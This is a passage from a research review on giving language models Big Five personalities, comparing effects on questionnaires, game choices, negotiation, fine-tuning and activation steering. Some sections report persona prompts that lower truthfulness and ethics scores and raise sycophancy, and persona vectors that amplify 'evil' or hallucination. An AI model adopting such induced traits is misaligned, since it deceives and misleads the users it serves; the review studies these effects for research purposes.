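The opposing argument draws on Whole Trait Theory, which grew out of Fleeson's research on how much people's behaviour varies from moment to moment. The theory treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extravert is sociable on average but has quiet moments, depending on goals, company and mood. The average is stable, and the variation around it follows a pattern. On this view, a model that was as extraverted at a funeral as at a party would be a poor imitation of an extravert.

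In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) apply the theory to language models. They gave an agent a high or low level of one trait and had it talk to a neutral agent in four situations: answering casual questions, demanding a refund from a seller, agreeing on which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone who had failed an exam. A judge model's ratings of high and low characters differed most in the casual questions and the artwork task, and less in the refund dispute and the comforting. Agents also behaved more neurotically in the dispute. Han, Kwon and Gratch argue that these are coherent adjustments to the situation, like those people make, rather than random fluctuations.

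The paper's own word counts give little support to the claim that the characters expressed their personalities differently in different situations. Agreeable characters used 10.3% positive words in both the casual chat and the angry dispute over a refund, while disagreeable characters used 4.6% in both. The other categories are almost as uniform. The variation could lie partly in the judging, because the judge's prompt described the dispute. This may have led it to rate an angry buyer as more neurotic, or to discount the anger as a product of the situation.

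The two sides also use "inconsistency" to mean several things, which different experiments could separate. Random variation is the easiest to rule out. If a character differs as much between two runs of the same task as between two tasks, the change of task doesn't explain the difference. In the GPT-5.2 dialogues, role and style explained much of the variation across repeated runs, so at least those shifts were systematic.

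Drift and adaptation make different predictions about what happens when a character returns to an earlier situation. Suppose an extravert and an introvert each have a casual chat, then a dispute, then another casual chat, all in one conversation. These invented extraversion ratings show what each reading predicts:

| Situation | Adaptation: extravert | Adaptation: introvert | Drift: extravert | Drift: introvert |
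|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Dispute | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Casual chat again | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The dispute brings the two characters closer together whether they are adapting or drifting, so a study that ends there can't show which is happening. The original difference between them should return with the original situation if they are adapting, but keep shrinking if they are drifting.

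The direction of the changes also helps show whether a character is adapting or losing its persona. An adapting character should move further from the model's default in some situations, as when an argument makes a hostile person more hostile. A character that moves towards the default in every situation is more likely to be losing its persona. The analytical agents of Frisch and Giulianelli fit this description, since writing a personal story doesn't require a careless person to become conscientious. The students with ADHD are a less certain case because, although they talked to the same friend throughout, a real student might also mention fewer difficulties once the conversation had moved on.

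Even a character that passed both tests might not adapt as a person does. To find out, researchers would need people with measured personalities to do the same tasks, and judges who didn't know which speakers were human. If introverted people became more assertive when demanding a refund, and introverted agents did so by a similar amount, that would be strong evidence that the agents were adapting as people do. Han, Kwon and Gratch plan a comparison with human conversations.

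## Choices in behavioural tasks

Most of the studies of conversation needed a judge to assess how a character came across. Choices are easier to score. If a model plays a cautious person and then turns over nearly every card in a gambling game, anyone can see the mismatch. Choices also matter more once a model acts on a user's behalf, because a persona that doesn't affect an agent's decisions changes little more than its tone.

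### Questionnaire scores as predictors of choices

Han and colleagues tested six base models and 12 instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning made the questionnaire scores steadier and made the traits relate to each other more as they do in people. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness tended to rise together as neuroticism fell, so the tuned models described fairly coherent characters. The researchers then checked whether these descriptions predicted the models' choices without an assigned persona.

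The 12 tuned models filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control one's impulses. In separate conversations, they played the card game, which measures risk-taking, and answered the moral dilemmas, which measure sycophancy, or giving in to the user's opinion. They also did tasks on two other subjects:

- Social bias: the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, for example Black or White.
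- Honesty: it answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. One score measures overconfidence and another measures whether the two ratings agree.

In the card game, the prompt gives how many of the 32 cards are good, how many are bad and what each kind is worth. A bad card also ends the game. The prompt then includes the instruction "Your goal is to maximize total points", and the model must reply with only a number from 0 to 32.

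Suppose there are 30 good cards that each add 10 points and two bad ones that each subtract 100 (invented values). Turning another card gains points on average as long as more than 20 good cards are left, because together they add more than the 200 points the bad cards would subtract. The first ten cards are therefore worth turning, the eleventh breaks even, and any after that lose points on average. A model that can do this calculation and follows the instruction will answer 10 or 11 whatever its personality. Most people probably don't do the calculation, so their temperament has more room to affect their choice.

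About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from human studies.

| Self-reported trait | Associations that were significant | Of those, in the human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 32% | 42% |
| Conscientiousness | 27% | 50% |
| Extraversion | 20% | 55% |
| Agreeableness | 27% | 75% |
| Neuroticism | 18% | 30% |
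| Self-regulation | 20% | 58% |

If the scores were unrelated to the choices, only about 5% of the associations should be significant. So the scores probably were related to the choices, but the associations went in the expected direction at close to the rate expected by chance. Agreeableness did better, with about 12 of 16 in the expected direction, but with six traits, at least one would do that well by chance about one time in five.

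The largest Qwen model stood out, matching the direction of the human associations in 82% of cases, counting those that were not significant, while the small and medium-sized models stayed near 50%. Luck is a less likely explanation for the 82%, but a model's trait scores tend to move together, so one chance match can produce several others.

These results provide little evidence about personas. Without an assigned persona, a model's scores varied only because the researchers changed the temperature, repeated the questions and switched between three bland system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The analysis therefore tested whether small differences between one model's answers predict its choices in the tasks.

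### Adding an agreeable or disciplined persona

In the last part of the study, Han and colleagues assigned personas. They told the model either that it was "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" and measured its sycophancy, or that it was "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented" and measured its risk-taking. They tried three styles of prompt from earlier research, each with three sets of adjectives.

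Their analysis works backwards. From a score, it tries to guess whether the model had the persona or not:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta z + \text{controls}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model had the persona, and $z$ is the score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the score predicts the persona. If an average score means a 50% chance that the model had the persona, a score one standard deviation higher raises that chance to 98% when $\beta$ is 3.95, but only to 51% when $\beta$ is 0.03, which makes the score useless as a predictor. The table gives the range of $\beta$ across the three prompt styles.

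| Persona | Score | β |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Disciplined | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Disciplined | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The models' questionnaire answers reliably reflected the assigned persona, but their choices in the tasks mostly did not. None of the effects on risk-taking was significant. The effect on sycophancy was significant for some prompts but not others, so the paper's summary describes the effect of personas on behaviour as "little or inconsistent" rather than absent.

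The gap between the two kinds of score is smaller than it looks from the coefficients, because $\beta$ measures how easy a change is to detect, not how large it is. If a persona raised a model's agreeableness from 4.5 to 5.0 every time, $\beta$ would be very large even though the score rose by only half a point.

The sycophancy result is compatible with an effect as large as the one in people. If the human correlations between traits and choices in economic tasks held for models, a persona that made a model one human standard deviation more agreeable than its default would raise its sycophancy by 0.10 to 0.20 standard deviations. This would give a $\beta$ of about the same size, which is within the observed range.

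A large effect was also unlikely because both personas were close to the models' default profile, and no model in this experiment played a hostile or reckless character. The researchers chose these two tasks because the tasks had produced the most counterintuitive results earlier, so the tasks may not be typical.

### Asking about the task itself

To address the objection that broad traits predict particular acts weakly even in people, members of the same group asked 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, about the specific behaviour the study would then measure (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). For a card game, for example, they asked whether the model intended "to flip cards carefully" rather than whether it was generally cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

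| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

These are correlations between the task-specific answers and the choices. Big Five scores had a correlation with choices no higher than 0.07 on any of the three tasks, even in the same conversation. Qwen 235B, the exception in the earlier study, had one of the strongest correlations between intentions and choices (0.72), but its Big Five scores barely predicted its choices. On a fourth task, which tested implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

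Most of the link for sycophancy disappears once the model can no longer see its earlier answers. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to priming. They asked models to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and the models tended to adopt the policy they had just read about. The stated intention therefore worked more like an instruction than a report of a disposition. For personas, this means that sufficiently specific text in the prompt can change these choices.

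The researchers also had the models play 30 varied characters. The characters' self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but no model gained a new link between self-reports and choices. This shows that what a character says about itself is a poor guide to what it does. The characters had no assigned trait levels, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether an anxious or a hostile character would have chosen differently.

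### Tasks that track personality in people

Another answer to the objection is to use only tasks that do reflect traits in people. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, wrote short scenarios in which the respondent picks a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. A judge model converts the number and the explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5. The researchers tested the scenarios on up to 94 people and rewrote those that didn't correlate with the matching part of a Big Five questionnaire. The final 11 scenarios had correlations of 0.21 to 0.54, which are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers kept revising the scenarios until they passed.

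They then told 14 models to be either high in a trait (target score 4) or low in it (target score 2). The table shows how far, on average, the scores were from the target.

| Model | Questionnaire | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.92 |

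In 12 of the 14 models, choices missed their targets by more than questionnaire answers did. Yang and colleagues present this as a gap between what models know about their character and what they decide, but the same figures show that the personas affected choices. A model unaffected by its persona would get the same score under both instructions, so it would miss the two targets by at least 1.0 on average. The 14 models missed by an average of 0.59. Only the tiny Qwen model was nearly unaffected by its instructions, and the choices of the newest models moved roughly half the distance between the targets or more.

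The true effect could be larger or smaller than this. A choice that overshoots the target counts as a miss, so a model that played a trait too strongly would look inconsistent. But the score also includes the model's written explanation, where a persona is easy to display, so scoring the numbers alone would be a stricter test.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because models can act on the persona but fail to apply it. When the researchers had models state their assigned traits, identify which ones were relevant to the situation and plan accordingly before choosing, the gap between their questionnaire answers and their choices shrank by 21% on average. In a comparison on seven models, just reminding them of the persona achieved most of that improvement.

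### Careless and unkind characters

Safety training might also explain why personas fail to change behaviour. If it keeps a model from giving in to users whatever its persona, the missing effect on sycophancy is a success, because a developer who asks for an agreeable tutor doesn't want one that accepts wrong answers to be nice. But safety training can't explain the result in the card game, where only points are at stake.

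Safety training does not protect honesty from every persona. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used the adjectives of Serapio-García and colleagues at full strength on models including GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. The character low in conscientiousness was "extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and had eight similar traits. Models playing this character scored 20 to 40 percentage points lower on safety-related tests, which covered truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy, and their general knowledge scores also fell substantially. High extraversion lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 4.6 to 9.4 points.

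The persona in these prompts was a single sentence, so brevity can't be the main reason for the weak results in Han and colleagues' study. Whether a persona opposes the model's default behaviour seems to matter more than its length. In support of this, *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found that instructions to be unkind, cold and harsh had large effects on how teams of models worked together, while instructions to be kind and warm had little effect, presumably because training had already made the models cooperative.

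Fitz and colleagues treat the lower scores as a safety risk, but the models could also be expressing the assigned personality well. An extremely negligent person would get multiple-choice questions wrong, and a model playing one can give wrong answers while still being able to give the right ones. One of the tests measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and a lower score on it hardly makes a model less safe. The result for a disagreeable, careless and neurotic character is more worrying. Its score on everyday moral questions fell by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, while its general knowledge score fell by less than 3, so carelessness alone does not explain the drop well. Fitz and colleagues used only one prompt format and warn that small changes in wording could alter the results.

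Milder effects also resemble human ones to some extent. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) changed models' traits by altering their internal activity instead of prompting them. Test scores moved in the direction psychologists would expect in 14 of 19 comparisons, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

### A dispute over a jersey

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) has data on two separate questions: whether a persona changes a choice, and whether it changes it as the same trait would in a person. In each of 248 recorded role-plays, two people argue over a jersey that one of them bought online for a sick nephew. They negotiate over a refund, an apology and the removal of negative reviews, and each is scored on how much they got of what they cared about.

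The researchers ran the same dispute between pairs of agents, 500 times with GPT-4o mini and 250 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent's prompt described each trait with three adjectives, using "very" or "a bit" to set the strength, and the profiles followed the distribution of traits among the human participants. These characters were therefore much less extreme than those in most of the other experiments. The table shows regression coefficients. A minus sign means that a higher level of the trait went with less of the outcome, and a dash means no significant effect.

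| Own trait and outcome | GPT-4o mini | Claude | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, final score | −4.38 | −2.50 | −4.48 | – |
| Neuroticism, accepting an offer | – | – | – | −0.26 |
| Extraversion, competitive tactics | 0.95 | – | 1.07 | 1.74 |
| Agreeableness, escalating the dispute | −1.37 | −2.45 | – | – |

Agreeable agents got worse deals in all three models, but in people no trait significantly predicted the score. Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and none of the models reproduced this. Personality therefore affected the models' choices, but largely in different ways from people's. The models also negotiated in a more businesslike way, relying on proposals and concessions, while people spent more time on the facts.

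The comparison between models and people is rough. A trait with no significant effect in 248 human dialogues may still have a small one, and when neither the model nor the people show a significant effect, this counts as agreement even if the data are just noisy. The researchers also made agreeable agents care more about the apology, because agreeable people did, and this may have affected the agents' scores. Still, agreeable agents did worse in every model, which makes sense if they are acting out their assigned personality, since an agent told that it is kind concedes more.

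### Cooperation and sharing

Economic games give the clearest evidence that traits can change choices. Many are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Sakai and others (2026) assigned Big Five traits to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a repeated version, and agreeableness led all three to cooperate, enough to raise concerns that they could be exploited. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved among neighbours and chose whether to cooperate with them. The correlation between their assigned agreeableness and their rate of cooperation was 0.55.

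That is far above the 0.10 to 0.20 typical of people in economic tasks, although assigned traits usually cover a wider range. Human studies also disagree about which traits matter. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* cites one study in which agreeableness predicted cooperation in a repeated game, and another in which low neuroticism and high openness did, but only when the players could win real money. A language model never plays for real money, so its choice may be closer to an answer about what an agreeable person would do. The stereotype links agreeableness to cooperation more strongly than people's actual behaviour does.

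Assigned traits also affect how much models share. In *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), a model decided how much of $100 to give an anonymous coworker. It gave more when its assigned honesty-humility was stronger, and the three traits tested had the same order of importance as in people. Even a very small model can produce large differences between personalities. In *NetworkGames* (2025), 3-billion-parameter Llama agents were assigned 16 personality types and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which some types were generous and others selfish.

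People also respond to an agent's assigned personality. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), human players cooperated most with an agreeable agent and least with an extraverted one, a difference of 16.1 percentage points in the later games. The agents' choices don't fully explain this, since the neurotic agent cooperated least, at 67.5%, yet people cooperated with it slightly more than with the extraverted one. The persona probably influenced players partly through what the agents said.

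A persona's effect on a model's choices in a game can depend on details that should be irrelevant. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five commercial models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one. At larger stakes, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona, as expected. A developer who tested a selfish character at only one scale could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about it.

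Assigned personalities mostly affect choices in which one option nearly restates the persona. A kind character cooperates, shares and concedes, and a negligent one gets questions wrong. These choices follow from the meaning of the words in the persona. In a gambling card game, being disciplined doesn't imply turning over any particular number of cards. Psychologists have found that people with more self-control tend to gamble more cautiously, but the prompt includes an instruction to maximise points, whatever the persona. Effects are also weak when the persona matches the model's default behaviour, as with agreeableness in a polite assistant. A fair test of the card game would therefore use a reckless character as well as a disciplined one, and leave out the instruction to maximise points.

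## Longer descriptions, fine-tuning and activation steering

A sentence or a list of adjectives is the easiest way to give a model a personality, but it works best on questionnaires. A developer who wants the personality to show elsewhere can write a longer description, train the model on examples, or change its internal activity as it writes. Researchers have tried all three, though they often measured the results with another questionnaire.

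### Does a longer description help?

Samadi and Nixon found that adding trait definitions to a one-sentence prompt did not significantly change BFI-44 scores. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, arguing that simulated personalities become more like human ones as their profiles gain detail and realism.

The study tested one model, DeepSeek-V3, with a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. In the first experiment, the model played five invented characters, using either a full profile or one cut down to a few facts, and filled in the questionnaire 300 times for each version. A clustering program then sorted the completed questionnaires by character, scoring 0.98 with the full profiles and 0.73 with the short ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Almost all of the difference came from two characters whom the short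 profiles described only as a 23-year-old woman and a 21-year-old woman at the start of her career, which gave the model no way to know how their personalities differ. The experiment therefore compares a description of a personality with no description, and gives little evidence about how long a description should be.

In people, average trait scores change with age in a similar way across countries. For the second experiment, Bai and colleagues had DeepSeek play 600 characters at a time and measured how far the characters' average age curves were from human ones, with 0 meaning identical.

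| Source of the characters | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Census facts that the model expanded into profiles | 70.3 |
| The same profiles, with an instruction not to seem perfect | 63.5 |
| Life stories of at least 2,000 words that the model wrote as a novelist | 51.2 |
| Fictional characters by human authors, from Wikidata | 23.8 |

Bai and colleagues call this a scaling law, but they never varied length alone, and the largest improvement came when the profiles were drawn from human fiction instead of being written by the model. The characters that the model expanded from census facts were too agreeable, too conscientious and too calm, while those from human fiction were much closer to people on all three traits. On extraversion, however, the novelist's stories were further from the human curve than the census profiles (31 versus 21). DeepSeek's training data may also have included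 text about some of the fictional characters, so the profiles may not have been its only source.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) varied the length of persona descriptions in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, but they studied political attitudes rather than traits. They had base models answer up to ten open-ended interview questions as an invented person, while a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or strayed into things like computer code. The researchers then placed the finished life story before survey questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other. Mistral Small's survey answers moved closer to real people's as the average story grew from 598 to 2,107 words. Rejecting the faulty interview answers also reduced the distance from human survey answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

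In one of the surveys, people rated members of both parties on qualities such as intelligence and morality. The table shows how much higher a party's own members rated it than the other party's members did, averaged over the two parties.

| Description of the character | Mistral Small | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts, including party | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Life story from a single question | 1.00 | 0.60 |
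| Life story from an interview | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| People, for comparison | 1.62 | 1.62 |

For Mistral Small, having any story at all produced nearly all of the improvement, while for Llama, lengthening the story helped almost as much as adding one. These are base models, so they may need more text than a chat model to continue in character. GPT-4o, which was given a life story and other models' comments on it, came closer to the human gap at 1.38. But its answers varied so little that Cohen's *d* was about 3.7, compared with 2.2 in people.

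The findings on length are compatible because the studies added different kinds of text and measured different outcomes. A definition of extraversion repeats what a large model has already learned, whereas a life story contains facts that it couldn't infer. Samadi and Nixon's characters were meant to be high or low on every trait, and their questionnaire scores were already near the ends of the scale, so a better prompt could improve them only a little. Bai and Kang compared their characters with real populations, in which most people are moderate. A long description can make a character less extreme and more specific, as Wigler and colleagues' 1,000-word prompts did, but a test for extreme scores wouldn't detect that.

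Neither study of persona length measured behaviour, so it is unclear whether longer personas would have changed more choices than the short ones Han and colleagues used.

### Searching for better wording

Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025), in *Profile-LLM*, used a model to search for a good personality description by trial and error. The model read the best descriptions so far, their scores and a few example situations, then wrote eight new descriptions. The researchers tested each one on scenario questions from TRAIT, added the results to the record and repeated the process up to 25 times. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the descriptions and played the characters.

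The final test has 800 questions per trait. An answer counts only if, for both the original question and a paraphrase, the character picks a response that fits the trait. Half of the options fit, so random answers would score about 0.25.

The search improved on the better of two fixed prompts by 0.04 or less for every trait except neuroticism. One fixed prompt describes the trait in terms from the BFI, and the other is the portrait Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write. The table gives the neuroticism scores, using the description found with Llama 3.1 8B for all four models.

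| Model | No persona | BFI description | Portrait | Description from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.99 |

Length doesn't explain these differences. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.41 with the portrait but 0.94 with a prompt that just called it an assistant with neuroticism. For openness, the equivalent bare prompt scored 0.48, compared with 0.85 for the BFI description, perhaps because "openness" on its own can mean frankness. So a definition can help a large model when the name of the trait is ambiguous.

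A questionnaire alone would not have shown how badly the portrait worked. With the portrait, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.32 out of 5 for neuroticism on the Machine Personality Inventory, close to the 4.55 it scored with the description from the search. On the scenario questions, however, the portrait only raised the model's score to the level of random answers.

According to the summaries Dai and colleagues publish, the search tended to produce stories rather than definitions. In one for openness, the narrator leads a mural project that unites a divided village, and in one for conscientiousness, a project coordinator copes with tight deadlines. The researchers tested these descriptions only with multiple-choice questions and questionnaires, and only for high levels of each trait, so their results don't show whether a neurotic character would also sound anxious in a conversation.

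### Training on examples of a personality

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that personality prompts often borrow their wording from the questionnaires later used to test the model. (Wenkai Li is not the Li who assigned speaker vectors to Twitter users.) They also think that a line such as "You are the life of the party" means little to a model, which has no social life. They wanted to train models on how people with known traits write, but they needed conversations and their source was 846,304 Facebook posts.

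They first trained five copies of Llama 3 8B, one for each trait, to complete posts by people in the top or bottom third of that trait. These expert models then helped the larger Llama 3 70B to write replies in everyday scenes. For every possible next word, the program adds the two models' scores:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{expert}}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the expert's influence, and the researchers used 0.5. As an invented example, suppose that after "I'm feeling", the large model gives "better" a score of 2 and "anxious" a score of 1. If those were the only options, a softmax would make "better" 73% likely. An expert in high neuroticism might score them 1 and 3. Both words would then have a combined score of 2.5, making them equally likely.

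This method produced 100,000 short exchanges. In one scene, a man called Sharif has helped a friend out of trouble. The extraverted reply suggests celebrating with a drink, and the disagreeable one begins "Save it, Sharif." People's posts influenced the choice of words, but a model wrote every reply.

Two graduate students compared 200 of the replies with ones that Llama 3 70B wrote from a one-sentence prompt. They thought the new replies expressed the trait better in 50% of cases and worse in 10%, with similar results for realism. The students weren't psychologists and agreed only moderately. Still, their judgments are the best evidence in the study that the method improves expression in a way people notice.

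Li and colleagues then used the exchanges to train Llama 3 8B and 70B in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two replies to the same remark, one high in the trait and one low, and trains the model to prefer the one that matches the prompt. Models trained either way still need a prompt that names the trait and its level. The table shows the difference in BFI scores between characters with high and low levels, averaged over the five traits. The largest possible difference is 4.

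| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence prompt | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 50-word description | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| List of adjectives | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| SFT | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| DPO | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Training did better than the one-sentence prompt but not better than the best prompts. Li and colleagues discount the longer prompts because those prompts share words with the questionnaires. The overlap is a fair reason to test the models outside the questionnaires, but it doesn't show that training works better. The 8B model trained with DPO also barely distinguished an anxious character from a calm one, with IPIP-NEO neuroticism scores of 3.8 and 3.7.

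In a test outside the questionnaire, the models replied in new scenes and a classifier judged which trait level each reply showed. Models trained with DPO expressed the assigned traits significantly better than prompted models, while those trained with SFT did about as well as prompted models. However, the classifier was trained on the same Facebook posts as the expert models, and DPO had trained the model to imitate the experts' influence. The classifier might therefore rate the DPO replies as closer to the assigned traits even if human readers saw no difference.

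The classifier's accuracy is also suspiciously high, at about 94% on Facebook posts it hadn't seen, even though a post is only a sentence or two and Park and colleagues' Facebook predictor was much less accurate. Perhaps the trait labels in the Facebook data were partly estimated from language, which would make them easier for a classifier to reproduce than questionnaire scores. On student essays with questionnaire labels, a classifier of the same type was right only 50 to 60% of the time, even after training on such essays.

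Changing a model's personality also changed its ability. These are percentages of correct answers from Llama 3 70B:

| Method | General knowledge, average of ten characters | School maths, neurotic character | School maths, calm character |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 74.5 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| One-sentence prompt | 62.4 | 26.0 | 89.4 |
| SFT | 72.2 | 76.0 | 87.3 |
| DPO | 52.0 | 15.2 | 91.0 |

Li and colleagues point out that calm and conscientious characters tended to do best, as such people do on reasoning tests. But anxiety doesn't make a competent adult fail 85% of school maths problems. The agreeable character trained with DPO also fell to 34% on general knowledge, which agreeableness doesn't explain. Some of these losses probably come from damage to the model or from a failure to answer in the required form.

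SFT looks much better here, because a tutor with an anxious persona still needs to be able to do maths. On one common-sense test, the score rose from 27% without a persona to about 76% with SFT. But 27% is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the training may have taught the model how to answer the test instead of how to reason. Overall, DPO had the clearer effect on dialogue but weakened the model's abilities more, while SFT preserved those abilities but was no better than a prompt at expressing traits in dialogue.

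### Whole profiles

Profile-LLM and BIG5-CHAT set one trait at a time. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, tried to train models to express all five at once. They used 2,467 essays by students whom a personality questionnaire had classed as high or low on each trait. They trained GPT-3.5 and four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to write an essay that fits a given profile. In the test, a model wrote an essay for each of the 32 possible profiles and then answered IPIP-NEO items in character. It counted as matching a profile only if all five trait averages fell on the correct side of 3.0.

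No version of any model matched more than three of the 32 profiles, and Gemma 7B matched three before any training. Guessing would match one on average, and a model that ignored the instructions and always showed the same profile would match exactly one. Guessing would produce three or more matches about 8% of the time, and the researchers tested dozens of versions, so the best results are not evidence of success.

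Rajput and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated their success by scoring each trait separately. Separate scoring does give higher scores. If a model gets each of five traits right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability only $p^5$.

| Accuracy on each trait | Whole profiles right | Expected matches out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1.0 |
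| 62% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 80% | 33% | 10.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 18.9 |

The errors are unlikely to be independent if a model keeps reverting to its default profile. Suppose it expresses three traits perfectly but always shows the default level of the other two. It is right half the time on those two, so its average accuracy is 80%, but it gets all five traits right for only eight of the 32 profiles.

This can't fully explain Rajput and colleagues' result. They say their single-trait accuracy was close to that of earlier work, which they put at 60 to 80%. At the upper end of that range, a model should match roughly eight to ten profiles. Three matches would be typical of 62% accuracy, so the models were probably not very good at single traits either.

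The models must be part of the reason. Serapio-García and colleagues had found that weaker models lost much of their range when a prompt set all five traits. Samadi and Nixon tested larger models on the same 32 combinations, and these kept high and low traits so far apart that, with a cut-off of 3.0, they would probably match most profiles without any training. GPT-3.5's single match before training is harder to explain, because in PersonaLLM it gave very different answers for high and low levels of all five traits.

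The scoring is also strict. A character whose neuroticism rises from 2.0 to 2.9 fails, just like one whose neuroticism doesn't change. The answer format used for this test runs from 1 ("very much like me") to 5 ("not like me at all"), which is the reverse of the usual order and could confuse a small model.

The essays were also poor training data. If a classifier trained on such essays barely beats chance, they contain few clues that a model could learn from. Rajput and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend collecting people's responses to specific scenarios. They also had no human readers assess the generated essays, so they would have missed any improvement in the writing itself.

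Their more positive finding was that training reduced the variance of questionnaire answers, for example from 1.80 to 1.23 for GPT-3.5 in one format. They present this as greater reliability, but it may mean that training made the characters more alike. They say they calculated the variance over the 32 profiles, and opposite characters should give different answers. If half of the characters answered 1 to an item and half answered 5, the variance would be 4.

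### Adding a trait to the model's internal states

Activation steering needs no change to the prompt and no further training. As a language model reads and writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every word, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic presented a way to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. They called it a persona vector. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describe the method. For neuroticism, it would work like this:

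1. Write instructions to answer as an anxious person, and matching instructions to answer as a calm one.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Choose a layer and average its activations over each answer, then over all the anxious answers and all the calm ones.
4. Subtract the calm average from the anxious average. The result is the persona vector.
5. Give the model an ordinary prompt and add a multiple of the vector to that layer's activation as it writes.

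Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one where the vector has the strongest effect. In symbols,

$$v = \bar a_{\text{anxious}} - \bar a_{\text{calm}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the model's activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Here is an invented example with three numbers instead of thousands. If the anxious answers average (3, 1, 0) and the calm ones (1, 1, 1), then $v$ is (2, 0, −1). With $\alpha$ = 0.5, an activation of (1, 2, 1) becomes (2, 2, 0.5). A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calm.

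The steering strength $\alpha$ has no universal scale. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses 200 for a Qwen model and 2,000 for a Gemma model. Steering too strongly can make the text incoherent. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows persona vectors through the training of the base model OLMo 3 7B, uses a strength chosen to keep the text coherent. A judge model scored both the trait and the coherence.

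Chen and others found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Adding a vector brought out the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. Later researchers used the same method for the Big Five, with one vector for each end of each trait. *Where is the Mind?* describes persona vectors as changing a model's behaviour in almost all contexts, which prompts often fail to do. That is a strong claim to base on traits as extreme as evil, which a judge can easily detect.

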